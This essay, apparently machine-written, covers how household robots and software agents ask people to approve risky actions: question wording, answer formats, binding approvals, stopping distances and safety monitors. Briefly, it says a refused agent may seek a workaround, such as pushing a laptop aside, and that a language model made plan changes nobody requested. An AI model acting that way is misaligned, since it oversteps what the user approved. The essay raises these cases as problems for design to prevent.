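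Zhao and colleagues argue that Pepper's physical presence engaged people in a way that a screen couldn't, but they didn't compare it with a phone or a loudspeaker. That comparison would be useful because few households will buy a second robot to report on the first. For approval from another room, a phone has the advantage of showing the robot's camera image, with the chosen jug outlined and its path drawn from above, so a user upstairs could at least see the laptop.

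## Wording the question and taking the answer

A phone can show a user upstairs that the robot will carry a jug over a laptop, but the text under the picture may be only "Proceed with step 7?" To answer properly, the user has to remember what step 7 is and work out from the picture what could go wrong, and many people will just tap yes instead.

A usable question gives the object, the action, the likely effect, any part of the effect that nobody can undo, and the robot's reason for asking. A first rewrite supplies the object and the action:

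"Shall I carry the water jug to the sink and empty it?"

The user can now object that they wanted to keep the water, or that the robot should take the other jug. But a user who skips the picture still learns nothing about the laptop. A second rewrite adds the danger and the reason:

"I'm about to empty the jug into the sink. It is half full, and I can only get it there by carrying it over the open laptop. A spill could ruin the laptop. Shall I leave the jug here, wait while you move the laptop, or carry the jug over it anyway?"

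If the robot's question says that clearing the table could ruin a laptop, and explains why, the user can weigh that risk against the benefit of a clear table. The explanation also lets the user see that moving the laptop would solve the problem.

The second version takes about 20 seconds to read aloud at 150 words a minute, which is the maximum for a question under the formula. That is acceptable for the jug but too long for the wine glass, where "Wine glass: dishwasher or by hand?" would be enough.

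Questions about different risks should also look and sound different. After an employee in Hawaii sent the public a false emergency alert in January 2018, the US Federal Communications Commission criticised the alert software. One reason was that drills and real alerts had the same confirmation sequence and wording, according to UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020). A robot has the same flaw if it asks "Shall I continue?" about both a sock and a jug of water.

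### What current prompts contain

Software agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, already routinely ask for approval. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 59 papers, 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and 26 security add-ons in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. Of the 21 systems, 15 pause for approval during a task.

The simplest prompts read "Allow this action?" with no context. More often, the user sees the raw command on a single line, which a programmer can judge but most other people can't. For a household robot, the equivalent would be a list of seven joint angles. Some prompts explain why an action is risky, and a few show the exact changes to a file, an outline of the plan, or a summary that expands to show details. But Wang and colleagues found that the most informative displays accompany file edits and whole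 plans, while the everyday prompts for single commands show the least.

The usual answers are yes and no, often with an "always allow" option that turns one yes into a standing permission. Each use of that option widens what the agent may do. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, finds only two that give users any way to narrow those permissions again. It also finds that commercial agents tend to offer automatic checks by another AI as the only alternative to constant requests, and users can't always control these checks.

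Both reviews catalogue features, so neither can show how often people refuse a bad request.

### Asking about the consequence

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured refusals, focusing on actions that look harmless by themselves. In their main example, a user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing what happened earlier.

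A robot might move a tea towel onto the hob to clear the worktop, then ask ten minutes later whether to turn on the hob to heat some soup. It needs to mention the towel in its question.

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and divided them among four interfaces. Each person judged 12 requests from an agent working with email, documents or purchases, half of which broke the user's rules. The first interface showed a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original rule and a log of every earlier step. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but put a statement of the combined effect directly above the buttons, with links to the steps that supported it. The statement didn't cover whether the action broke the rule.

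| | Short description | Exact details | Rule and full log | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Most of the 31-percentage-point drop in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. Rearranging that information around the consequence accounted for about 8 points, and that part is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the estimate was 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. People decided about five seconds faster with the rearranged facts, and workload was roughly the same for the two fuller interfaces. Both were much more demanding than the short description.

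Even with the best interface, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30, whether they saw the log or the combined statement. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too compressed for such cases.

The formula's catch rate rose from 45% with the short description to 76% with the combined effect, and its needless refusal rate rose from 8% to 14%. If the same rates applied to the jug, describing the combined effect would prevent another €9.25 of damage per trip on average and take 17 more seconds of the user's time, worth €0.07.

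If only 3% of plans were bad, about six out of seven refusals would be needless with either wording. Over a thousand trips, the better question would lead the user to refuse about 23 of the 30 bad plans and 137 good ones. With the short description, the user would refuse about 14 bad plans and 81 good ones. Catch rates would probably be lower at home, because half the requests the volunteers saw were bad, which gave them reason to stay alert.

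### When the effect is physical

A software recorder can log exactly which file an agent sent and to whom, but a home robot has to estimate most of the equivalent facts. It infers the water level in the jug from a camera image, and a spill is only a possibility, so the question should say that a spill "could" ruin the laptop. A figure such as "3% risk" is worth including only if the maker has counted spills over many trips.

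In a home, the robot's record will also nearly always have gaps, because people and pets move things while the robot is in another room. In a test without human reviewers, the software behind the combined statement found 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps when its record was complete, but only 64% when parts were missing. Hossain and colleagues' software gives a separate verdict, "unknown", when it lacks evidence. A robot can likewise tell the person what it doesn't know, for example by saying "I can't see what is behind the jug."

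The robot should ask before it lifts a jug of water. Waiting for an answer is harmless while the request is still in a queue, but riskier once the robot is holding 1.5 kilograms of water by a wet handle. The robot should also mention anyone close to its route, because the person answering may be upstairs, and those at risk of getting wet may not have heard the question.

### Ways to answer

| Answer | What it tells the robot | Main weakness |
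|---|---|---|
| A spoken yes | Somebody said yes | It may have been part of another conversation |
| A tap | Somebody touched the button on this phone | It takes almost no thought |
| The name of the object | The person knows which object the robot means | It doesn't cover the route or the effect |
| A choice between two plans | The person prefers one, or tapped the first | Both plans may have the same fault |
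| A change to the plan | The person understood at least part of it | It is slow, and the robot may make the wrong change |

A spoken answer suits someone with wet or full hands, and a tap suits someone in a noisy room or on another floor. Designers can easily improve the buttons by labelling them "Carry over laptop" and "Leave jug" instead of "Yes" and "No", so that a user who reads nothing else still learns about the danger to the laptop.

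Having the user name the object makes it harder to reply automatically. In a hospital trial, requiring clinicians to retype the patient's identity reduced orders for the wrong patient. In a home, naming the object would help stop the robot from using the wrong jug, but someone could correctly say "the jug" every evening without thinking about a laptop nearby.

An attentive user has to compare the plans to choose between them. A designer might shuffle the order to stop people from always tapping the first plan, but an inattentive user would then pick at random and be right at most half the time if only one plan is good. That could be worse than not asking, since the robot's own first choice was correct in 62% of cases in KnowNo's office kitchen experiment. So shuffling makes sense only when the robot has no good reason to prefer either plan.

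The user also needs a way to reject both plans and a way to say they are unsure. *ProCompNav* (2026), a paper on robots that search for a particular object, compared typed answers with buttons for yes, no and "don't know". In an approval step, "don't know" should keep the robot still and show the user more detail.

### Changing the plan in plain words

Often the best answer is a yes with a change, such as "yes, with less water". Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani (2025), in *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning*, built a system that accepts such answers. A robot arm's software derives a plan from one video of a person doing a task. It then describes each position of the tool in words, giving the nearest part of the other object, whether the tool is above, touching or below it, and how far the tool turns. The user asks for changes aloud, GPT-4o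 rewrites the plan, and the arm moves only when the user sends the final version.

In one test, the arm had to pour water from a jug. The camera had misjudged the height, so the plan put the spout below the rim of the glass and the jug hit the glass. A researcher asked the system to pour without touching the glass and to tilt the jug back afterwards. GPT-4o changed "below" to "above" and added a final upright position, and the arm poured successfully. When the researcher asked for less water, GPT-4o reduced the steepest tilt from 90 to 60 degrees.

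Ten people, four of whom had never programmed a robot, then used the system to extend a plan for wiping a tray. They made 24 requests and were satisfied with 17 of the changes, partly satisfied with four and dissatisfied with three. After a failed change they could restore the previous plan and rephrase the request, and everyone ended up with a plan that worked. They knew from the start that the plan was incomplete, so the experiment did not test whether they would notice a fault.

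In a further test, GPT-4o itself wrote 20 requests to pour more or less water. An experimenter judged 17 of the resulting changes satisfactory. In one failure, the response to "Could you stop before the glass gets too full?" only slowed the movement that tilts the jug back. In another, a request to leave a little less space in the glass made the jug tilt less, when it should have tilted more.

GPT-4o also sometimes made changes nobody had requested. A robot should therefore treat an edited plan as a new plan, point out what has changed and ask again. If users caught half of the bad plans for the jug but 15% of their corrections failed unnoticed, the effective catch rate would fall from 0.50 to about 0.43. That would cost an average of €2.25 per trip, compared with €0.08 for a second question.

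### Silence, overlapping questions and misheard replies

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists options for designers to handle a question nobody answers. The program can refuse the action after a time limit, wait indefinitely, or wait and send one reminder. The list is based mostly on Joshi's own desktop program, with informal observation of ten others, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of what works.

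For the jug, waiting with one reminder seems best, since the robot can clear the plates in the meantime. But it shouldn't wait indefinitely halfway through a job, with a tap running or the freezer open. It should ask before starting such a job, and if it has to pause partway, it should first turn off the tap or close the freezer.

When the program can tell that nobody is present, Joshi recommends refusing immediately and giving the absence as the reason. A home robot could leave the jug and mention it when somebody comes back. It should record that nobody answered, because if it logged a refusal, it might later infer that the owner likes jugs left on the table. Joshi also warns that a bare "denied" encourages an agent to look for a workaround. A robot told only that it couldn't carry the jug over the laptop might push the laptop aside.

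If two questions are open at once, the robot can apply an answer to the wrong one. Suppose it asks about the glass and then, before anyone replies, about the jug. If it stores only the latest question, a "yes" meant for the glass approves the jug. Joshi's remedy is to give each request its own identifier and reject any answer that doesn't match an open request. On a phone, each question can have its own card. In speech, the robot should ask one question at a time and name the object again when it acts on the answer, for example by saying "Taking the glass."

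Misheard speech is most dangerous when it turns a refusal into approval. If the software misses the first word of "Don't carry it", it registers the opposite instruction. "Carry it" and "leave it" are safer replies because neither contains the other. The robot should also stop at anything that sounds like a refusal, but ask again when a yes to something dangerous is unclear.

A robot can also misunderstand a reply that it has heard correctly. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), 18 people shared household tasks with a mobile robot that could propose, accept and decline steps in conversation. In one case, the robot asked a person packing a gift for help with the lid. The person replied that they could help, but wanted to flatten the tissue paper first. The robot took this as agreement and moved on to the ribbons. "Yes, but"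 is a common way to refuse politely, and an approval step should treat it as a request for a change.

By discussing who should do what, the robot in the same study raised acceptance of its requests for help from 55% to 86%. Such persistence is useful when a robot needs someone to cut open a package, but in an approval step, rephrasing the question after a refusal gives a bad plan a second chance to be approved. If the user had an independent 50% chance of refusing a bad plan each time, only a quarter of bad plans would be refused both times. People who have spotted the fault will usually refuse again, but a tired user may give in.

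Some users can't easily speak or tap. For someone who can operate only one switch, the robot can highlight the options in turn, and the user can press the switch to select one. With three options highlighted for three seconds each, a round takes nine seconds. The robot should treat no press as no approval. Someone whose speech the software often misrecognises could choose a gesture or a sound that always means stop. A veto window protects these users poorly because it may close before they can respond.

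### Who may say yes

A household can reasonably let anyone refuse a robot's action but only certain people approve it, because mistakenly refusing to let it move a jug does less harm than mistakenly approving a move that ruins a laptop. One option in Joshi's catalogue works this way. A person can deny a request from a notification on a locked phone but can't approve it there.

A child should be able to stop the robot but not authorise it to carry hot food. A guest may not know the household's rules, but if an action could damage the guest's laptop, the guest is the right person to ask, because the robot's owner has no particular right to risk someone else's computer. A carer could approve routine tasks that the resident has agreed to in advance, but the resident should still be able to refuse any of them.

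To apply such rules, the robot has to know who is answering. A login on a phone is fairly good evidence, though people sometimes leave phones unlocked. A voice from the next room is weaker evidence, and it could come from a television.

The Federal Communications Commission also criticized Hawaii's software for letting one employee both issue a real alert and confirm it. The same problem arises when a remote operator confirms their own decision. An operator who overlooks the laptop when deciding to lift the jug will probably overlook it again when confirming. For the riskiest actions, the householder or another operator should confirm the decision.

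### Undo instead of a warning

An older argument is that designers should avoid such questions altogether. A slide in the University of Alberta's *Human Error* course material illustrates it with a user who deletes a file called "masterpiece". The computer asks for confirmation twice, and the user says yes both times and notices the mistake only after the file is gone. Donald Norman, who wrote *The Design of Everyday Things*, explained that such questions fail because the user confirms the action, which they did intend, without checking which file it applies to.

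Jef Raskin, an interface designer who started Apple's Macintosh project, argued that people can't help forming habits. According to van Rossum's summary of the argument in *Are Confirmation Dialogs Harmful?* (2005), people soon click OK automatically, before they have read the question. Raskin's son Aza concluded in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* that software should delete a file at once and let the user bring it back. Platt goes further in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* and says that confirmation boxes shouldn't exist anywhere.

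The formula can show where undo works. Let h be the share of bad results that somebody notices in time, and u the cost of putting one right. Acting first and offering undo is better than asking when

p × h × (L − u) > p × d × L − c

The left side is the loss that undo prevents, and the right side is the loss that a question prevents, minus the cost of asking. Suppose a tidying robot has a 5% chance of treating an important letter as rubbish, which would cost €100. With a catch rate of 0.5, asking is worth €2.42. Undo is worth €3.99 if the robot keeps discarded papers in a box for a week, the owner notices 80% of the mistakes, and each one takes a minute to put right.

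For the jug, u is as large as L, because undoing the damage means buying a new laptop. The left side is then zero, and the condition becomes the original question of whether asking is worthwhile. Van Rossum, writing about software, notes that there are arguments against the extreme version of Raskin's view, and a wet laptop is a clear example of that view's limits.

Some apparent undo functions only delay the action. Matuschak points out in *Prefer undo to confirmation steps* that Gmail lets people take back an email only by holding it for several seconds before sending it. The equivalent for a robot is a veto window. The delay works fairly well for email because the sender has just pressed the button and is still looking at the screen, but a robot's user may be elsewhere.

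A robot can still make part of the job reversible. It could pour the water into a bowl instead of down the sink, so a user who wanted the water can have it back. Carrying the water over the laptop would then be the only step the robot needs to ask about.

Another of Jef Raskin's ideas is more useful than undo for that question. In a passage that the technical editor Hart quotes, Raskin asks designers for interfaces in which habits can't cause the user problems. A robot could make the first and largest button "Leave the jug" and put "Carry it anyway" behind a second screen. If carrying the jug by hand takes 30 seconds, a user who taps the large button out of habit loses about €0.12 a night, while one who approves the trip out of habit loses €30 on average.

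## Carrying out only what was approved, and stopping when things change

Suppose the robot asks whether to put a wine glass in the dishwasher or wash it by hand, and the user taps "Dishwasher". The robot clears the plates first, so two minutes pass before it reaches for the glass. By then a child may have pushed the glass across the table, somebody may have filled the top rack, or the robot may have changed its plan because a plate didn't fit.

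*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a robot can understand an instruction correctly and still act in the wrong place if it planned from an outdated record of the scene. Plans also change for good reasons. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes planning as continuing throughout a task, because objects move and actions fail. The robot therefore needs a way to check whether its next action is still the one the user approved.

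### Tying a yes to one action

European rules already link the code a customer enters for an online payment to the amount and the payee. The customer has to see both, and a change to either makes the code invalid. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same idea to software agents. In its design, an approval covers exactly the action that runs, works once and expires. Trusted software also writes the approval request from the stored action, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's own description. The tests used simulated approvers and language models instead of people, so they show that tying an approval to one exact action can work, but not how carefully people read the requests.

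A payment either matches the approved one or doesn't, but a glass is never in exactly the same place twice. Binding for a robot therefore needs tolerances. Kodathala and colleagues allow for something similar, since an approval in their design can leave a detail open within a stated limit. For the wine glass, the robot might store the following record (the figures are illustrative):

| Item | What the user approved | Check before each step |
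|---|---|---|
| Object | This glass, empty, within 50 cm of where it stood | Does it match the stored picture, and is it still empty? |
| Destination | A free space in the top rack | Is a space still free? |
| Fallback | The place where the glass stood | Is that place clear? |
| Speed | At most 0.25 m/s | Does the next movement stay below this? |
| Grip | At most 5 newtons per finger | Does the next command stay below this? |
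| Expiry | One trip, within ten minutes | Has the robot used the approval, or has the time run out? |

The earlier grip formula gives about 2 newtons per finger for a dry 200-gram glass and 4 for a wet one. A limit of 5 newtons allows both but not the 30 that a wet jug might need. A robot with a learned policy can check each short burst of commands against such limits before carrying it out.

If every check passes, the robot continues. If it can't tell whether a condition holds, it should look again before asking the user. The two-armed system in *Bridging Task Planning and Execution for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) does this. If a check fails and waiting is harmless, the robot asks the user again. It stops at once if the next movement would exceed a limit or if a person is in the way.

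After a failure, the same system tries the smallest remedy first. It repeats a step that made some progress, repairs a step by changing its actions, or makes a new plan for the rest of the task. It gives up when it runs out of attempts. The user's approval normally covers repeating a step, as long as the checks still pass. It covers a repair only if the new movement stays within the recorded limits. If the system makes a new plan, the user must approve whatever has changed.

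A robot that changes its plan partway through a chore doesn't have to ask the user to approve the whole chore again. The planner in *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) inserts corrective actions and keeps the unaffected parts of the remaining plan. The user would then have to approve only the inserted actions and any later step that they make more dangerous. For example, if the robot inserts "move the jug next to the laptop", it also has to reconsider a later step that reaches across the jug.

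The expiry time covers changes that the cameras can't detect, such as a guest deciding to have more wine. If something relevant changes every 20 minutes on average, at random times, the chance of at least one change within t minutes is

1 − e^(−t/20)

This is about 10% after two minutes and 39% after ten. Ten minutes is therefore too long while people are at the table, but probably fine once they have left.

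### A moved glass, a different glass and a full rack

If a child has pushed the glass 30 cm to the left, the robot first has to correct its record of where things are. *CarryOn* (2026), a system for robots that assist people at home, requires this update whenever the robot finds an object's remembered place empty. If the planner leaves out the update, another part of the software sends the plan back.

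The glass still matches the picture, is empty and is within 50 cm of its old place, so the robot can compute a new path and continue. It should ask again if the new path crosses the laptop, because the user approved a trip that didn't. If the child is still holding the glass, the robot should stop. A glass that has moved 30 cm towards somebody's plate is within the limit but may be back in use, so asking again is sensible.

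If somebody has put a crystal glass where the ordinary one stood, a robot that recorded only the position would put the crystal in the dishwasher and log the action as approved. The picture in the record is there to prevent this. How sure the robot needs to be follows from the formula for asking. With a loss of €100, a catch rate of 0.5 and a cost of €0.08 per question, it should ask if the probability of a harmful swap is greater than

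0.08 / (0.5 × 100) = 0.0016

The robot should ask unless it is at least 99.84% sure that the approved glass has not been swapped for another. Recognition software may not be that reliable with transparent objects. In a household with six identical glasses, the user could approve "any glass of this type" instead, because swapping one for another does no harm.

The robot should check whether the rack is full before it lifts the glass. If it is, the robot should leave everything where it is and ask: "The top rack is full. Shall I leave the glass on the table or put it by the sink?" It should not take out a bowl to make room, though that would be a planner's obvious solution, because the user has said nothing about the bowl. If the rack fills up while the robot is carrying the glass, it can put the glass back where it stood and then ask. The approval should include this fallback position so that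 the robot doesn't have to hold the glass until somebody answers.

### Noticing that a plan is out of date

In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of people's reactions to robot errors outside the laboratory, one robot dropped a coffee capsule on the floor. It then mimed putting the capsule into the machine, closed the lid and brewed plain water. A check before each step could have stopped it after the first mistake.

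A method for such checks comes from Yu, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Failure-Resilient Lifelong Learning Agents through Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning*. Before each step, the software turns the camera's colour and depth images into a scene graph, which lists the relevant objects, their states and how they relate to each other ("mug near coffee machine"). It compares this graph with graphs from earlier occasions when the same step was possible. The similarity score is

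S = (S_node + S_edge + S_struc) / 3

The three parts measure how well the objects match, how many of the relations match, and whether each object has about as many relations as before. If no stored graph scores above a threshold (85% in the main tests), the software uses GPT-4o to check whether the step can still work. If it can, the software stores the new scene as another example. If not, GPT-4o generates an explanation of the problem and extra steps. In one example, the robot is about to put a mug into a coffee machine that already contains a cup, so the new plan first moves the cup to the counter.

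The researchers tested the method in a simulated kitchen on RoboFail, an existing set of 100 failure scenarios, and on 150 scenarios of their own:

| Method | Success on RoboFail | Success on the new scenarios | Average time on the new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes the plan | 0% | 0% | 109 s |
| Checks after each step | 67.8% | 66.7% | 169 s |
| GPT-4o judges the camera image before each step | 46.8% | 50.0% | 210 s |
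| Compares scene graphs before each step | 72.0% | 78.7% | 143 s |

On RoboFail, checking beforehand was only about four percentage points better than checking afterwards. The difference would matter more if the robot were handling real glasses, because noticing a breakage afterwards doesn't help much. But every scenario contained a fault, so the success rates don't show how often the software would change a good plan. With an approval step, such a change could lead to an unnecessary question for the user.

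A single similarity score can also hide a change when the graph contains many objects. If the graph contains two objects and a third appears, the object score is at most 2/3, which is low enough to attract attention. If it contains 20 objects and one more appears, the score can be as high as 20/21, or 95%, so one cup in the wrong place could go unnoticed in a cluttered kitchen. Yu and colleagues reduce this problem by limiting the graph to objects that matter for the step. For an approved action, checking each recorded condition separately is safer, because a full rack is still a problem even if 19 other details are correct.

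The method also compares the current scene with past successes, not with the user's answer. If the robot has often put glasses of many shapes in the dishwasher, a scene with a crystal glass may look normal. The method can therefore supplement a record of the approval but can't replace it.

### Predicting the next movement and aborting it

A check before each step can still miss changes that happen during the step. *ProAct-VLM* (2026) gives the example of a robot told to put a cup on a stand. If somebody removes the stand during the movement, the robot may let go of the cup at the planned position anyway. Large vision-language models are too slow and need too much computing power to check the scene continuously, so two recent systems use much smaller networks to judge the next movement.

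*ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) checks a learned policy's grasps half a second before the gripper closes. A world model uses the current images and the policy's planned commands to predict the scene half a second after closing. Its prediction is a short list of numbers that summarises the images, which is faster to produce than video. A simple classifier then estimates from those numbers how likely the grasp is to fail, and the robot aborts the grasp if the estimate is above a threshold. The check takes about 22 milliseconds.

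The researchers tested it on a two-armed robot with 50 live attempts per object:

| Object | Failed grasps caught | Good grasps blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 88% | 8% |
| Box | 100% | 25% |
| Pencil | 86% | 11% |
| Towel | 76% | 4% |

In these tests, the robot only paused after an abort, holding the gripper open for five seconds. It then continued so that the researchers could see whether the grasp would have failed. ContactGuard cannot recover after an abort, and the researchers leave that to other software.

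Nearly half of the attempts were failures, which would be a very high rate for a household robot. Suppose instead that 2% of grasps fail, and that the monitor catches failures and stops good grasps at the same rates as it did with the cup. In a thousand grasps, it would catch about 18 of the 20 failures and stop 78 good grasps. If the robot asked the user after each abort, it would ask 96 extra questions, about four-fifths of them needless. The user has already approved picking up that glass, so it would be better for the robot to back off and try again, and to ask only after several failed attempts.

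*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checks every burst of movement instead of only grasps. Before the robot moves, the video network in its own policy generates a rough picture of the outcome. A small network called Safe-Guard compares that picture with the current images, the arm's position and the planned commands, and gives the movement a risk score. If the score is too high, the robot retreats a short distance, takes new images and proposes another movement. In simulation, three rejections in a row trigger a protective stop. The check adds 32 milliseconds.

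To train Safe-Guard, the researchers spoiled good demonstrations, for example by opening the gripper slightly while it carried something, and recorded what happened. The resulting 25,000 or so examples include collisions, dropped objects and a knife moving towards a person's hand.

In 400 simulated trials of four familiar tasks in new scenes, Safe-Guard reduced the share of trials with a hazardous event from 27.0% to 10.8%. On four tasks it hadn't seen in training, the share fell only from 29.8% to 17.3%. A home robot would often face unfamiliar tasks like these. The researchers also staged three kinds of hazard for a real arm, after adapting Safe-Guard with 258 examples from that robot. Hazards occurred in 43 of 60 runs without Safe-Guard and 6 of 60 with it. Safe-Guard raised three false alarms in 60 runs with no obstacle.

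The results also show why a collision check isn't enough for a glass or a jug. In simulation, a checker with exact knowledge of the objects' shapes cut trials with unwanted contact from 52 to 11. But it cut trials in which an object lost its support, for example by slipping, only from 56 to 49, while Safe-Guard cut them to 25.

A large general-purpose model wouldn't necessarily be a better checker. On 300 test questions about whether a movement was dangerous, Safe-Guard scored 94.2%, GPT-6 Astra 72.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 63.3%. The score is the average of the share of dangers detected and the share of safe movements accepted. But the general models had no training examples and didn't see the predicted outcome. In questions with a knife, they tended to react to the knife rather than to the position of the hand.

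Frequent checks add up to frequent false alarms. In one simulated test, Safe-Guard rejected 82% of hazardous movements and 5.3% of safe ones. If a trip consists of ten safe movements and the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one needless retreat is

1 − 0.947¹⁰ ≈ 42%

The check's mistaken rejections matter little if the robot retreats and tries again by itself. Average success on five real tasks was 74.0% with the check and 75.5% without it. But if the robot asked the user after every rejection, it would interrupt two in five trips unnecessarily.

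### Mistakes that only the user can recognise

Both systems predict physical failures, so neither would stop a robot that misheard a request and smoothly put the wrong glass in the dishwasher. Camera images also can't show that the guest wanted more wine, that the glass was a present, or that the user has changed their mind. The user has to notice such mistakes and needs an easy way to report them.

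The simplest way is a button that means "something is wrong". In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction*, Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026) put one on a tablet for people being served by a mobile robot in a mock restaurant. The user presses it without having to explain the problem, and GPT-4o uses the original order and the list of actions so far to infer what probably went wrong and change the plan. If the robot has just picked up a drink, for example, GPT-4o may infer that it is the wrong one and send the robot to look for another.

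With the button available, the robot completed 43 of 50 tasks, including 8 in which the button was used to recover. In an earlier round without the button, it completed 21 of 38. The success rate rose from 55% to 86%, but different people took part in the two rounds. Without the eight recoveries, the second round's success rate would still have been 70%, so the button accounts for only about half of the improvement.

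People pressed the button eight times, and the robot recovered eight times. This suggests that it recovered whenever someone pressed the button, and that nobody pressed it in the seven tasks that failed. Users therefore caught about 8 of 15 failures, or 53%, even though they were watching the robot closely at an event. Terashima and colleagues report that some users didn't notice the failure, and that others, especially children, noticed but didn't press the button. They expect people at home, who won't watch constantly, to catch fewer failures.

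People's average anxiety on a five-point scale was 2.2 with the button and 3.1 without it, although most never pressed it. A stop or correction button may be worth having for the lower anxiety alone. But the anxiety scores don't show that it prevents damage, and some household mistakes, such as getting a laptop wet, are much harder to fix than serving the wrong drink.

The robot can't tell from a button press what is wrong, so its new plan is a guess. Fetching another drink based on a guess is harmless. But if someone presses the button while the jug is moving towards the laptop, the robot should hold the jug still and state its guess about what is wrong before it tries anything else.

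### Correcting a robot while it moves

Users can tell a robot aloud what to change. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, tested spoken corrections with 18 people aged 74 to 90. A mobile robot scratched their arms, fed them applesauce and wiped their forearms with a dry cloth. They could tell it to move closer to the elbow, go faster or press more gently. GPT-4.1 translated each request into a change of position, speed or force, and the robot said what it was changing or asked what the person meant.

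People used the corrections to move the scratching to the marked spot and make the feeding three to four times as fast. On average, the robot changed its movement 1.7 seconds after the end of a request, but it didn't pause until the person had finished the sentence. If a sentence takes two seconds, a robot at this study's top speed of 10 cm/s moves another 20 cm before it pauses. That is acceptable for scratching an arm but not for a jug that is about to hit something. A robot should therefore listen for the word "stop" separately and react to it without waiting for the end of the sentence or for a language model.

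The speed cap also shows how corrections and approvals can work together. Requests to go faster added up, but they could not take the robot above 10 cm/s. A household robot could similarly accept "slower" or "more gently" immediately, but accept "faster" only up to the approved limit and require a new approval to exceed it.

People could tell whether the robot had changed position but not whether it had changed its force. In one condition the robot listened, paused and then carried on as before. Participants rated this a clear failure for the scratching, but most rated it a success for the wiping, and some said they had felt the pressure change. So if a user says "hold the glass more gently" and the robot does nothing, the user may believe the grip is safer. The robot should report the force it is actually using. One participant warned that spoken confirmations could become annoying over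 time, so a brief "lighter now" would be better than a full sentence.

Interruptions to a longer chore are harder for the software to handle because it has to combine the new request with a half-finished plan. For *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs* (Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues, 2026), four of the researchers typed requests to direct a virtual robot around a simulated home. The robot paused after each action so they could interrupt. One told it to move an egg to the counter and then wrote, "actually take it to the pot".

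GPT-5 mini interpreted 67% of all requests correctly, but only 50% of the interruptions after a successful step and 42% of those after a failed one. A smaller model, Qwen3, scored 50% and 30%. There were fewer than 40 interruptions of each kind, and an interpretation counted as correct only if the model named exactly the right actions and objects. Real interruptions would probably be harder to interpret, because people would speak them while the arm was moving.

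When the models could answer "continue the old plan from here" instead of writing out every remaining step, GPT-5 mini's accuracy after successful steps rose from 24% to 50%. That option also suits an approval step, because the steps the user has already approved don't change and the user has to check only the new ones.

When someone interrupts, the robot should therefore stop immediately, without trying to work out why. It should then treat the request like any other edited plan, stating what has changed ("egg into the pot, then the rest as before") and waiting for a yes.

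### How far the hand travels before it stops

A stop command takes effect only after the person has reacted, the signal has reached the robot and the arm has braked. If the hand moves at speed v and all of this takes t seconds, it travels at most

x = v × t

At 0.5 m/s, the robot's hand would travel 0.6 metres in 1.2 seconds, but the true distance is slightly shorter because the hand slows down at the end. If the person takes 0.9 seconds to react, the signal takes 0.1 and steady braking takes 0.2, the distance is 0.5 × 1.0 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 metres. On a dinner table, that is easily enough to carry a jug from a safe place to above the laptop.

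The 1.2-second figure assumes someone watching with a finger near the button, and it leaves little time for recognising the mistake. *Mirror Eyes* (2025), a study that timed 33 people saying "stop" to a robot, explains that a person first has to understand what the robot is doing and then see that it doesn't fit the goal. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, people took 18.8 seconds on average to react to a robot's errors. Those times varied enormously and measure any visible or audible reaction, not button presses, so they can't simply replace the 1.2 seconds. But they suggest that many people would press the button long after the jug had passed the laptop.

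Software that watches people's faces doesn't solve this. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), five people reacted, on average, at about the time an error began, but the software took about six seconds to detect it from their expressions. The table shows how far a hand would travel during different delays.

| Delay | At 0.1 m/s | At 0.25 m/s | At 0.5 m/s |
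|---|---|---|---|
| Quick press on a button (1.2 s) | 0.12 m | 0.30 m | 0.60 m |
| Two-second sentence, before the robot reacts | 0.20 m | 0.50 m | 1.00 m |
| Software that reads faces (6 s) | 0.60 m | 1.50 m | 3.00 m |

The same equation gives a speed limit for the approval. If the jug starts 15 cm from the edge of the laptop and a stop takes 1.2 seconds, the robot should move no faster than 0.15 / 1.2 = 0.125 m/s there. It can go faster elsewhere, and slowing from 0.5 m/s for only half a metre adds three seconds to the trip. Harder braking would shorten the stopping distance a little, but stopping from 0.5 m/s within 0.2 seconds tilts the surface of the water by about 14 degrees, and sloshing can add to that. Water would spill from a full jug, though probably not from a half-full one.

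Even at a suitable speed, a stop button mostly protects against mistakes that develop slowly while someone is watching attentively. It doesn't help when a glass slips, because the glass falls from table height to the floor in about 0.4 seconds. Automatic checks suit slips better. WAtcher's check takes 32 milliseconds, during which a hand moving at 0.5 m/s would travel only 1.6 cm, and it runs before the risky movement begins.

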